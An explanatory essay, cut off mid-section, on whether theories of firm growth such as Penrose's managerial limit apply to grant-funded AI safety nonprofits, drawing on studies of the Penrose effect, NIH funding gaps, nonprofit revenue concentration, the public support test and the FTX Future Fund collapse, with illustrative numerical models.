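# Do theories of firm growth fit grant-funded AI safety research nonprofits?

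## What do theories of firm growth say, and what do they assume?

A theory of firm growth explains what limits how fast a company can grow or how large it can become. Economists and management scholars have written such theories since at least the 1930s, almost always about companies that sell something for a profit. The best known is Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). People who fund and manage AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, now apply these theories to grant-funded nonprofits. These nonprofits have few or no paying customers, their researchers disagree about what to study, and they rely on a few senior people. Whether a theory of firm growth fits them depends on what it claims and assumes.

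Redwood Research, in Berkeley, California, is an example of an AI safety research nonprofit. Its staff study, among other things, how a developer could safely use an AI system even if the system were working against the developer. Redwood's funding has come mainly from grants. The largest were from Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

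The nondistribution constraint is the legal rule that a nonprofit may not pay its surplus to owners. A share is a claim on surplus, so a nonprofit cannot sell shares and must pay for growth with grants, donations, fees or loans.

The market test is customers' willingness to pay for a firm's product, which helps the firm decide whether to expand, change or drop it. Redwood publishes its research for free, so it has no sales figures to use in such decisions.

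A field is preparadigmatic if its researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Many people in AI safety describe their field this way, though others disagree.

A rate limit caps how fast an organisation can grow, and a size limit caps how large it can become. A firm that faces only a rate limit can reach any size given enough time. The binding limit is the only constraint that, if relaxed, would let the organisation grow now.

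### Penrose's argument

The economist Edith Penrose wanted to know whether something in the nature of any firm limits its rate of growth. She joined a project on the growth of firms under her teacher Fritz Machlup, and spent the summer of 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, a large chemical manufacturer (Langlois, 2024, *Edith Penrose*). Economic theory at the time treated a firm as little more than a decision about price and quantity. In a 1984 lecture, she said of other economists that "their firm had no 'insides', so to speak" (quoted in Michie and Oughton, 2024, *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*).

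Penrose defines a firm as a collection of productive resources (people, equipment, knowledge) under one administrative organisation. It expands when somebody plans the expansion by choosing a project, finding the money and the people, and fitting the new activity to the old ones. Penrose holds that the managers already in the firm must take part in this, because otherwise the new activity would not be an expansion of that firm. They need not control every detail, but they must at least "know and approve" the plans, a phrase that *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) quotes from her book.

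Penrose argues that hiring does not immediately relieve a shortage of managers, because a management team consists of people with experience of working together, and a firm cannot hire that experience from outside. How a firm makes decisions is too complicated to write down for a new arrival to follow. Even an able outsider therefore starts without the knowledge that makes a manager useful in that particular firm, and learns it by working beside the existing managers, which takes up their time. Mahoney, paraphrasing Penrose in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, writes that a firm needs its existing managers even to greet the newcomers, let alone to install and instruct them.

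In any year, the same managers have to plan and run the expansion and bring on the people who will staff it. Their hours are fixed in the short run, which limits how much the firm can expand. A firm that grows faster than its people can gain experience working together becomes less efficient. It also slows its next round of growth, because overstretched managers do little mentoring and fewer new managers develop.

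The limit recedes once a new plant or department is running. Its problems start to recur and managers develop routines for handling them, which frees the time they had spent on planning. The previous year's recruits also now have enough experience to plan and to train others. The firm then has more managerial time than its current operations need, and because much of that time is worth more inside the firm than outside it, the firm has a reason to expand again. Penrose described this in a chapter called "The Receding Managerial Limit". In her account, management limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become.

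Penrose argued that a firm need not become unmanageable as it grows. According to Connell (2007), in *Fritz Machlup's Methodology and The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*, she conceded that costs would have to rise with size if nobody in the firm ever learned anything. But firms avoid this by subdividing functions and decentralising, and managers learn to do this through experience. Penrose names three possible limits on growth (managerial ability, markets, and uncertainty with risk). She argues that uncertainty restricts expansion only as far as managers are scarce, because managers can reduce it by gathering and weighing information, which takes their time.

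### Tests of the Penrose effect

If the argument is right, a firm that grows fast in one period should grow more slowly in the next, because its existing managers must both plan the expansion and absorb the newcomers. Later writers named this the Penrose effect. Tan and Mahoney list six studies of the effect, published between 1970 and 2003, and judge their combined evidence "supportive, but not robust." The strength of the effect varies with the kind of expansion and the firms in the sample.

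Some of those studies look at the demand for managers. Two from the 1990s found that American companies that expanded by franchising grew faster than companies that opened and ran their own outlets. A franchisee runs the outlet as his own business, so each new outlet takes less of the parent company's managerial time. This fits Penrose's theory, but franchisees also put in their own capital, so franchising would also help a company short of money grow faster.

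Tan and Mahoney looked at the supply side. They followed 118 investments that 92 Japanese manufacturers made in 79 American industries between 1978 and 1990. For each investment, they measured employment growth between the first and fourth years after entry and between the fourth and seventh. The Penrose effect does not appear across the whole sample. The correlation between growth in the two periods is 0.17, which is positive but not statistically significant.

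Within the sample, fast early growth went with slower later growth where the parent firm had sent few people from headquarters to its American operation, and also where industry output had fluctuated widely around its trend. Firms that had operated longer in Japan before entry were better at growing in two successive periods. Earlier experience in other foreign countries made no clear difference. These results fit Penrose's theory fairly well, since it takes people from headquarters to teach local recruits how the firm works, and an unpredictable market leaves managers less time to teach and makes the lessons harder to draw.

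The statistical evidence for the pattern is weak, though. All the significance tests are one-sided. The coefficient for market uncertainty is about 1.9 times its standard error, which is significant at the usual 5% level on a one-sided test but falls just short on a two-sided test. The result for headquarters staff weakens to the 10% level when the regression includes all the conditions. The full set of variables accounts for 27% of the variation in growth.

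Their earlier paper on the same kind of investment, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), found that rapid growth hurt later growth in industries with much tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down), strong global links between operations, and high unionisation.

*Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007) reports a much larger test, from Sweden. The sample was the 6,433 private enterprises in the official register that had at least 20 employees in November 1996 and had grown over the preceding decade. The paper separated organic growth, where a firm creates new jobs itself, from growth by buying other firms. In years when a firm was growing, faster organic growth in each of the previous three years predicted slower organic growth in the current one, and the association was about the same size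 for all three years.

That result held only in the growing years, which made up 47% of the observations. Over all years together, the coefficients were of similar size but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Lockett and colleagues defend the restriction on the ground that Penrose wrote only about growing firms. It is still awkward, because it selects observations by the quantity the regression is meant to explain. The register also left out firms that had dissolved by 1996, so companies that went bankrupt because they hired too fast are missing. These would be the most extreme cases of the Penrose effect, and leaving them out probably makes the effect look smaller.

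The same study also offers a rival explanation for the slowdown. A firm uses up the easy opportunities close to its existing business first, so later growth is harder however much time its managers have. In support, Lockett and colleagues found that firms that had recently bought others grew faster organically afterwards. The rival explanation fits this result because an acquisition's new products and knowledge would open fresh opportunities, whereas on Penrose's account the merger should have tied up managers and slowed growth. Lockett and colleagues also report that the economist Paul Geroski thought the costs of adjusting to growth leave little visible trace in company growth rates.

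The makeup of the top management team also seems to matter. Chen, Kang and Butler (2018) found in *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth* that the Penrose effect was likely in listed Taiwanese manufacturers whose top managers were similar in education, function and time on the team. A higher share of executives in charge of specific functions may weaken the effect.

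Researchers have found the effect in several countries, but each time in only one part of the sample, and that part differs from study to study. "Supportive, but not robust" is therefore a fair verdict. The test can also miss the effect, because managers with foresight will slow growth before the strain appears. And one early researcher, T. Y. Shen, argued that without a managerial limit, growth rates in successive periods would correlate positively, because larger firms have economies of scale. On that view, a managerial limit could be slowing growth even when the correlation is near zero. If Shen is right, a simple correlation cannot refute the theory.

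All of these samples consist of commercial firms, most of them manufacturers. The Penrose effect was clearest where knowledge was tacit and the environment uncertain. Research fits both conditions, which is a reason to take the effect seriously for a research nonprofit, but these studies don't show how large it would be there.

### Span of control, Brooks's law, knowledge hierarchies and absorptive capacity

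Span of control is the number of people one manager can supervise well. When a firm outgrows its managers' spans, it adds a layer of management, which adds salaries and distorts instructions on their way down and reports on their way up. The economist Oliver Williamson built a model of firm size on this distortion in 1967. If each layer carried out 90% of what the layer above intended, about 66% of the original intention would be carried out after four layers. At some point the loss from another layer exceeds what the extra workers add, which limits the firm's size in a way that Penrose's argument does not.

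Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Newcomers have to learn the project from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. Coordination also takes more work, because among $n$ people there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs who may need to talk, which is 10 pairs in a team of five and 190 in a team of twenty. These effects limit how fast any single project can add people, and how large a team can get if its members cannot divide the work cleanly. An organisation can partly avoid both limits by running separate projects.

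Theorists of knowledge hierarchies, building on Luis Garicano's work from 2000, treat a firm as a way to save experts' time. Workers solve routine problems and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and passes up a share $p$ of them, and each problem passed up takes the expert a fraction $h$ of a day. One expert can then serve $1/(hp)$ workers. If $h$ is a quarter and $p$ is a fifth, that is 20 workers; if workers pass up half their problems, it is eight. The theory thus implies a limit on the number of workers per expert, which falls as the work becomes less routine and rises as workers learn more.

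Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends on what the staff already know. A company without chemists, for example, is a poor judge of a discovery in chemistry. Because such knowledge builds on itself, the theory implies that a firm can learn only so fast, and that a firm that neglects a field may find it hard to enter later. For nonprofits, the term is used more loosely to mean how many people or how much money an organisation can take in over a period without losing quality.

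### An illustrative model of a research organisation

This example uses invented numbers to show how a rate limit of Penrose's kind works. A research lead is a senior researcher who chooses projects and supervises others. Suppose an organisation has four leads and 20 other researchers. Each lead spends 25% of their time on their own research, so together they have three lead-years a year for everyone else. Each established researcher needs 0.1 lead-year of supervision a year, so supervising all 20 takes two lead-years and leaves one.

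A newcomer needs 0.2 lead-year of supervision in the first year, twice as much as an established colleague. The free lead-year therefore covers five hires, so the organisation can grow by 25%, from 20 researchers to 25. Even if it has a hundred good applicants and money for fifteen hires, it cannot grow faster, because its leads have no more time to supervise.

In the second year, suppose the number of leads has also risen by a quarter, to five. They have 3.75 lead-years for others, the 25 researchers use 2.5, and the remaining 1.25 cover about six hires (6.25, to be exact), which is again 25%. In general, with $L$ leads and $R$ researchers,

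$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{0.75\,(L/R) - 0.1}{0.2}$$

and only the ratio of leads to researchers enters. As long as leads and researchers increase in step, the organisation can go on growing at 25% a year to any size. This is Penrose's conclusion in miniature, a cap on the rate and none on the size. If the number of leads stayed at four, by contrast, growth would slow every year and then stop.

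The Penrose effect appears if the organisation hires eight people in the first year, when its leads have time for only five. The eight need 1.6 lead-years, and the leads find the missing 0.6 by cutting their own research from one lead-year in total to 0.4. The organisation starts the second year with 28 researchers, who need 2.8 lead-years in total. Even with five leads, only 0.95 lead-year is then free, enough for between four and five hires. Growth falls from 40% in the first year to about 17% in the second.

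The result is sensitive to the inputs. If leads kept half their time for research, supervising the existing 20 would use up the rest and the organisation could not hire anyone. If each newcomer needed 0.3 of a lead-year rather than 0.2, growth would drop from 25% to about 17%. The largest omission is the time it takes to develop new leads, which the calculation sets at zero. Growing at 25% requires one new lead each year for every four existing ones, and in Penrose's account the existing leads would have to spend time developing them.

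### What the theorists took for granted

In a passage that Connell quotes, Penrose limits her analysis to the incorporated industrial firm "operated for private profit and unregulated by the state", so a grant-funded nonprofit is outside her stated scope. Langlois places the book in a period when large corporations run by salaried managers dominated American industry.

Much of the reasoning, however, does not depend on the restriction. The claims that managers need shared experience and that newcomers take up time do not involve profit. Michie and Oughton stress that Penrose did not require managers to share a single goal such as maximizing profit. She connected growth with "attempts of a particular group of human beings to do something", and the people at a research nonprofit are such a group. It therefore makes sense to consider the assumptions one at a time.

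**Sales finance growth.** A company that sells more can hire out of revenue, and can borrow or sell shares against the profits it expects. Penrose takes a broader view. By Connell's account, she counts fundraising among the services that a firm's entrepreneurs provide, along with ideas for new products and the recruitment of managers. On this view, capable people go out and raise the money. But she assumes there are investors who expect a return, and the nondistribution constraint prevents a nonprofit from raising money from those who want a share of the profits.

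**Profit signals when to grow.** Penrose states this assumption in her text. Her firms pursue long-run profit, so they keep looking for more profitable uses of their spare resources. She writes that growing demand, which firms learn of through "price changes and other sorts of market information", strongly influences where they expand. She adds that managers act on their own picture of the market, which may be wrong. The environment eventually confirms or refutes that picture, which for a chemical company happens through orders. An organisation without this market test needs another way to discover its mistakes.

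**The task is known.** Penrose does not state this assumption, and an episode at Hercules seems to contradict it. Langlois relates that during the Second World War the company developed a cellulose gum to replace a lubricant it could no longer get. Its managers were sure the gum had other uses but didn't know what they were, so they advertised in the trade press for suggestions. Soon a wide range of companies was buying it. Penrose's firm can therefore make a product without knowing what it is for, as long as there are customers who can work out its uses.

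She assumes something closer to a known task when she describes training. In the passage that Tan and Mahoney quote, she says new managers must learn "the best way of doing things" in their circumstances. Existing staff can teach this only if they have found a best way, or at least agree on a good one. The knowledge-hierarchy model depends on a similar assumption, since passing a problem up helps only if someone above can solve it. In a preparadigmatic field, the most senior people may not know the answer or even agree on the question.

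Penrose assumes that a firm can train managers but cannot hire people who already have experience of working in it. Recruits gain that experience by working with the firm's existing managers, and the managerial limit on growth recedes only because they do. Her theory covers only firms that are "enterprising and possess competent management" (quoted by Lockett and colleagues), and on their reading it also assumes that opportunities for growth never run out. The training assumption matters most for organisations that depend on a few research leads. If it takes five years to turn a good researcher into a lead, or if many good researchers never become one, the limit recedes slowly or not at all. Penrose's limit on the rate of growth would then act as a limit on size.

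## What does lumpy funding do to hiring?

Penrose counted fundraising among the services that capable people in a firm provide. In a grant-funded nonprofit, those people may raise enough money and the organisation may still hire too slowly because of when the money arrives. Salaries are due every month for as long as someone works there. A funder awards a grant in a single decision, often for only a year or two, and may restrict it to one project.

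Companies also face lumpy funding. Start-ups, for example, rely on periodic investment rounds. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares to cover a gap between grants, and a bank has little reason to lend against a renewal that the funder has not yet decided on.

The organisation in the earlier example has four research leads and 20 other researchers. If each person costs $250,000 a year, it spends $6 million a year, or $500,000 a month. Suppose a funder gives it $12 million for two years. After 18 months it has $3 million left, enough for six more months. If the grant is 80% likely to be renewed, a candidate offered a job at that point has a one-in-five chance of losing it within months of starting, and may well decline if they have another offer. Hiring therefore bunches in the months after a grant arrives and nearly stops before it ends, even though the grant exactly covers two years of spending.

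A hiring freeze does more than delay growth, because research leads cannot save unused supervision time for later. With steady funding, the organisation grew from 20 researchers to 31 in two years. If it freezes hiring for the first year, its leads still have time for only five newcomers in the second, and it ends with 25. To catch up, it would have to hire 11 at once. Supervising them and the existing 20 would take 4.2 lead-years, but the four leads have only four, even if they give up their own research. So uneven funding lowers the rate of growth even when the total is unchanged.

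### Epoch AI's grants

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI and builds tests for AI systems, publishes its donations of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving:

| Year of award | Months | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | June | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | February, April | $7.1 million |
| 2024 | April | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | March, April | $8.6 million |
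| 2026 | March, July, October | $26.1 million |

The nine add up to $47.8 million, and a single grant of October 2026, for $22.7 million, is nearly half of that.

The page gives the month of each award but not the period it covers, so these awards can't be treated as yearly income or used to calculate a growth rate. If the October 2026 grant is for three years, it comes to about $7.6 million a year, which is less than Epoch's awards in 2025. If it is for one year, Epoch's budget has roughly tripled.

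Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.5 million for general support in April 2025 and made its next general grant 18 months later. In between, it gave $2.74 million for a tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. The tracker grant can pay people who work on the tracker, but not an economist who works on something else. Three of the nine grants are restricted in this way, but they make up only about 7% of the money, so restrictions look like a small problem for Epoch. Timing and dependence on one funder look like bigger ones. Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the dollars listed on the page, and the other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million. These figures exclude paid work and small gifts.

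### What funding gaps did to biomedical laboratories

The best evidence on how a funding gap affects staff comes from American biomedical research, where university laboratories depend largely on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The standard grant, the R01, runs for four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory has to apply for renewal. About one in five successful renewals starts more than 30 days after the old grant has run out.

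*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) uses payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories that had such a gap with laboratories whose renewal came on time. In laboratories with only one R01, spending began to fall behind the comparison group about three months before the grant expired. At its lowest point it was 96% below the comparison group, and it caught up about nine months after expiry. Over the 16 months from the first drop, these laboratories spent 52% less, mainly because they paid less to employees. Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending stable. The estimated effect on publications was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

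*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked grants to the tax and earnings records of laboratory staff. The sample has about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01 grant, and about 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one. After a funding gap, staff of the single-grant laboratories were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. Roughly half of those people had left the country. Staff who stayed in work in the US earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Most of the effect was on graduate students and postdocs, and faculty employment did not change. The study found no effect on staff of laboratories with several R01s.

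All of these grants eventually came through. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months, so the harm seems to come early. Tham and colleagues interviewed lab heads, who gave some reasons. One university's union contract required six months' warning to staff whose funding was not secure, so the lab had to warn them before anyone knew whether the grant would come through. Another lab head lost a technician who had found a new job by the time the money arrived.

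Funding gaps are not random, and the NIH may renew the laboratories it thinks best first. But controlling for how often a lab had to resubmit its application did not change the main results, and laboratories with a second grant showed no effect, which also suggests that money is the cause. The 3-point figure understates the disruption, because someone who moved to another laboratory still counts as employed.

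Funding gaps probably affect AI safety nonprofits in the same direction, but I would not assume the effect is the same size. University contracts protected the faculty, but a research lead at an independent nonprofit usually has no such contract, so a gap could affect the people who are hardest to replace. AI safety researchers can also often move to an AI company for higher pay, so a gap would hurt them less than it hurts a biology postdoc, but more of them might leave. On the other hand, a private funder can tell a grantee its plans months ahead, if it has the staff to reach a decision by then. NIH applicants typically wait between eight and 20 months from application to money, and the interviewed lab heads complained that the agency told them little.

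### Reserves, longer grants and shorter contracts

An organisation can protect its staff from gaps by holding a reserve. The cost shows up when it grows. Suppose the nonprofit wants a year's spending in the bank. Each new researcher then needs $250,000 for the first year's cost and another $250,000 to keep the reserve at a full year. Growing by 25% from a budget of $6 million takes $3 million in new money, and only half of it goes on research. In general, an organisation with budget $B$ that grows at rate $g$ and holds $r$ years of spending in reserve needs

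$$B \, g \, (1 + r)$$

in extra money for the year. With six months in reserve the same growth costs $2.25 million. A large balance can also work against the organisation, because a funder who sees it may decide that somebody else needs the next grant more.

The laboratory heads in the study by Tham and colleagues preferred another kind of buffer, a second R01 grant, to which they could move salaries if the first lapsed. Their universities offered some bridge funding, but rarely enough to avoid losing people.

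Longer grants shift the burden from the nonprofit to the funder. A funder who makes only three-year grants, and renews a third of them each year, can redirect only a third of its budget in any one year. This matters in a field where a funder may change its mind about which research is promising. There is some evidence that longer funding improves research. Tham cites a study which found that Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, who get longer grants and more freedom than R01 holders, were more likely to write high-impact papers and explore new directions. Because the programme changed both grant length and freedom, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from length.

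Short contracts put the risk on staff. Some of the laboratory heads timed their hiring to the grant cycle, so that postdocs would be leaving anyway around the time the money might lapse. This avoids dismissals but takes more of the research leads' time. At the supervision rates of the earlier example, someone who stays two years takes 0.15 lead-year per year of work, and someone who stays five years takes 0.12. A team of two-year staff therefore needs a quarter more supervision than a team of five-year staff for the same amount of research. Few of the two-year staff will stay long enough to become leads, and in Penrose's account the managerial limit recedes only if some staff become leads.

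Short grants may also change what people study. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, most of the researchers who commented on grant length thought short grants endangered long-term work, and one described a focus on "short term deliverables". One researcher disagreed and thought the pressure to produce results helped. These are opinions from people who depend on grants, so they are weak evidence about the research itself.

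### After a boom

A surge of money can also do damage. Congress roughly doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then nearly froze it. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that NIH spending after inflation was 6.6% lower in 2007 than in 2004.

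Their explanation is based on the theory of business investment. Hiring depends on how fast the budget grows, so it can fall sharply when the budget stops growing. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, ten leave each year, and funding grows by 12% a year, which was about the real growth rate during the doubling. Laboratories then hire 22 people a year, ten as replacements and 12 for growth. If funding stays level the next year, they hire only the ten replacements, so jobs for newcomers fall by more than half without any cut in funding.

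The NIH also made cuts. It made 20% fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003, while applications kept rising because researchers who feared for their laboratories applied more often. The boom had already drawn in many more applicants. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that applications for research project grants rose from about 24,400 a year before the NIH's budget doubling to 34,700 in 2003. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of PhD faculty at medical schools grew by 48% between 1993 and 2004 and then levelled off. Much of the harm fell on the young researchers whom laboratories had taken on during the boom.

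The effects of the extra money are hard to judge. Using national surveys of postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003, Hur and colleagues found that postdocs stayed longer in temporary posts and, as a group, published no more than before. But the last survey came just as the boom ended, which is early to judge research that takes years. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a gradual increase would have achieved more, because doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles the cost. Their argument is close to Penrose's, but applies to a whole field rather than a single firm.

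The NIH has to spend each year's budget within the year, but a foundation can hold money back, and a nonprofit with a large grant can spread it over several years if the funder agrees. Freeman and Van Reenen proposed a similar reserve for universities, built from a small addition to each grant, to cover later gaps in funding.

### Many kinds of income, or many funders?

Boards and advisers often tell nonprofits to diversify their income. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) tested whether this makes income steadier. It used tax filings from 1991 to 2003, covering almost 300,000 organisations according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. It measured volatility as the gap between an organisation's revenue and a statistical model's prediction. It measured concentration by squaring each source's share of revenue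 and adding the squares, so an organisation with a single source scores 1 and one with three equal sources scores a third. Organisations with a more even mix had steadier revenue, though an organisation's size mattered more than its mix.

The index counts kinds of income, and Carroll and Stater used three (earned income, investments and contributions). A nonprofit funded only by foundations therefore scores 1, whether it has one foundation or 20. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, recalculated the index with three, four, seven and 13 categories for 103,701 nonprofits, and found that coarse categories often hide relationships that finer ones reveal. But even with 13 categories, all direct gifts fall into one. None of these versions measures how much a second or third foundation would steady an AI safety nonprofit's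 income, which is what the nonprofit most needs to know.

Other work suggests that gift-funded organisations have less stable revenue. Denison, Yan and Butler (2019), in *Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue*, studied about 104,700 US nonprofits from 1998 to 2003. Organisations that got ten percentage points more of their revenue from contributions, in place of government grants, had revenue growth about 0.6 points higher on average. The standard deviation of that growth, which measures how much it varies from year to year, was about 2.9 points higher. The regressions explain less than a tenth of the variation between organisations, so they predict little about any one of them. The benefit of diversifying revenue is also less reliable than Carroll and Stater's result might suggest. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* warns against taking it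 for granted, and a dissertation by Su Young Choi, using data from 2004 to 2012, found that it shrank during the recession that began in 2008.

Researchers at Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits, studied how large nonprofits had grown. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Fine (2007) found 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in yearly revenue. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, which on average supplied just over 90% of their money. Bridgespan's 2024 update in the Stanford Social Innovation Review found nearly the same pattern in 297 organisations. Large gifts from foundations and individuals were the dominant source for only two organisations in the first study and for 33 (12%) in the second.

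This doesn't show that concentration causes growth, since both samples contain only organisations that succeeded. Bridgespan's own later work weakens the case further. Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025), in *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*, drew a random sample of 175 smaller nonprofits in three sectors. In 74% of them, one category supplied at least half of the revenue. Leaving out those with too little data to classify, the share is about 87%, and it did not vary with size. If small nonprofits concentrate almost as often as big ones, concentration cannot be what made the big ones big. (The studies set the bar differently, at 50% of revenue for the small organisations and 60% in the 2024 update for the large ones, so the comparison is rough.)

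Foster and Fine also found that the large organisations relied on one type of funder but had several funders of that type. Youth Villages, a charity for young people, got over 90% of its money from state contracts, but those contracts came from different departments and states. For AI safety nonprofits, the equivalent would be several large foundations interested in the field, but at present one funder is far larger than the rest.

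### The public support test

American tax law gives a nonprofit another reason to want more than one funder. It divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation pays a tax on its investment income and faces stricter rules on dealings with insiders. Its donors can usually deduct less, and other foundations must monitor their grants to it more closely. A research nonprofit funded by gifts usually qualifies as a public charity by passing the public support test, which requires at least a third of its support over a five-year period to come from the general public, government or other publicly supported charities. Gifts from any other single donor count as public support only up to 2% of the nonprofit's total support.

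Suppose a nonprofit receives $20 million over five years. One private foundation gives $15 million, and the other $5 million comes from donors who each give less than $400,000. The 2% cap is $400,000, so only $400,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support. Public support is therefore $5.4 million, or 27% of the total, which is below the legal threshold of one third. If the foundation gives another $5 million, the share drops to 22%, even further below the threshold.

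With $P$ from small donors and $F$ from the one foundation, the nonprofit passes if

$$\frac{P + 0.02\,(P + F)}{P + F} \ge \frac{1}{3},$$

which works out at $F$ no larger than about 2.2 times $P$. In the example, the foundation could give about $11 million. This is a size limit on the organisation, and the breadth of its other support sets it.

A new organisation does not have to pass the public support test in its first five years, and an established one loses its public charity status only after failing two years in a row. A nonprofit with at least 10% public support may keep its status if it can show that it is trying to attract more. The legal source of the money also matters. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. Because the charity is legally the giver, these grants have counted in full as public support, though the US Treasury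 said in 2017 that it was considering a change. Open Philanthropy recommended grants from both a private foundation, Good Ventures, and a donor-advised fund, so the same donors' money could help or hurt a grantee on the test, depending on its legal source. A public list of funders like Epoch's does not show that source. The test probably gives most AI safety nonprofits some legal work and a reason to seek smaller donors, but it seldom stops their growth outright.

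### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has suddenly lost a major funder once, in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had opened that February and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million, including grants for AI safety. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November as FTX was failing, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

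Grantees who had hired staff expecting the promised money now had to pay salaries without it. Open Philanthropy, the remaining large funder, invited them to apply for replacement funding. But it also paused most new commitments in AI safety and related areas for a time while it worked out how much it could afford, so it became more cautious just as more groups needed its money.

Grantees also risked losing money they had already received. An American bankruptcy estate can try to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million grant because the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers and creditors. In 2023 FTX's estate sought information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several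 effective altruism projects, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A grantee in this position has to hold its reserve for a possible claim and cannot use it to keep staff.

These cases show how losing a funder affects payroll, but not how many researchers lost jobs or how many planned hires were never made. Nobody seems to have tracked these grantees' staff as Tham and colleagues tracked laboratory workers. The field kept growing afterwards, which suggests that other funders replaced much of the lost money.

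### Donors with shares in AI companies

The wealth behind AI safety grants increasingly depends on the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, owe their fortune largely to Facebook, now Meta. Moskovitz also joined the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led that round and is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch lists both Tallinn and the fund as donors. Anthropic's early employees hold shares that some of them intend to give away.

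If these donors' fortunes move together, having several of them protects a nonprofit less than it seems to. Similarly, Choi found that diversification helped least during recessions. The nonprofit's own savings can add to the exposure. Epoch AI keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that they would gain in the scenarios where its work matters most. That reasoning holds for those scenarios, because rapid progress in AI would probably raise both the share prices and the demand for Epoch's research.

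A fall in AI share prices can shrink both a nonprofit's donations and its reserve. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year, gets $8 million of it from donors with AI shares, and has $5 million in reserve. If the shares lose half their value and the donors halve their giving, the nonprofit is short $4 million a year. A reserve held in cash would cover that for 15 months. If half the reserve was in the same shares, it would shrink to $3.75 million and last about 11 months.

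A rise in AI share prices causes a different problem. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale or goes public, so donors may all receive cash at about the same time. AI companies are then also likely to be paying their researchers more, and nonprofits compete with them for the same people. If a nonprofit's research leads have no time for more new hires, it can save the extra money for leaner years, provided that its donors accept a large balance and it doesn't invest that balance in AI shares.

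## What takes the place of paying customers?

Sales pay for a firm's growth and show whether people will buy what it makes. In a large firm, they also let head office judge a department by its profit without studying its work. Grants can replace the money, but they provide much less information. A nonprofit that gives its research away therefore needs other ways to decide when to grow, whom to trust with decisions and what to stop.

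### Growing before the product is ready

Start-ups often hire before they know whether customers want the product, so their record gives some idea of how risky that is. In *When do startups scale?*, Lee and Kim (2024) used job advertisements to date when young American companies began to expand, counting from a company's first advertisement for a manager or a salesperson. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where both work, reports that the data covered 6.3 million advertisements from more than 38,000 start-ups.

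Lee and Kim expected early expansion to make a company harder for competitors to copy, but also to commit it to an idea that may be wrong. In the data, the cost of committing early was larger than the benefit. Companies that expanded six to 12 months after their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, and Lee and Kim found no sign that they were more likely to go public or find a buyer. The early companies also did less A/B testing, in which a company compares how different users respond to two versions of a product.

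This doesn't prove that early hiring causes failure, because impatient investors or overconfident founders could lead to both. Based on the study, Lee advises waiting for product-market fit, which is evidence that customers want the product enough to pay for it. The start-ups waited about four years on average before expanding.

An AI safety nonprofit has reason to hurry because dangerous AI systems may arrive soon, in which case four years of small-scale trials could be too long. It doesn't need to hurry to stay ahead of imitators, because it wants other people to copy its results. Even if it hurries, it needs some evidence that its research is correct and that somebody can use it to reduce the risk.

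### Substitutes for a sales figure

Citations are the easiest evidence to count, but a wrong result can attract many of them. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments other teams had tried to repeat. Papers whose results could not be repeated received more citations than those whose results were successfully repeated, even after the failures became public. A nonprofit that always expanded its most cited team could therefore expand one whose results were wrong.

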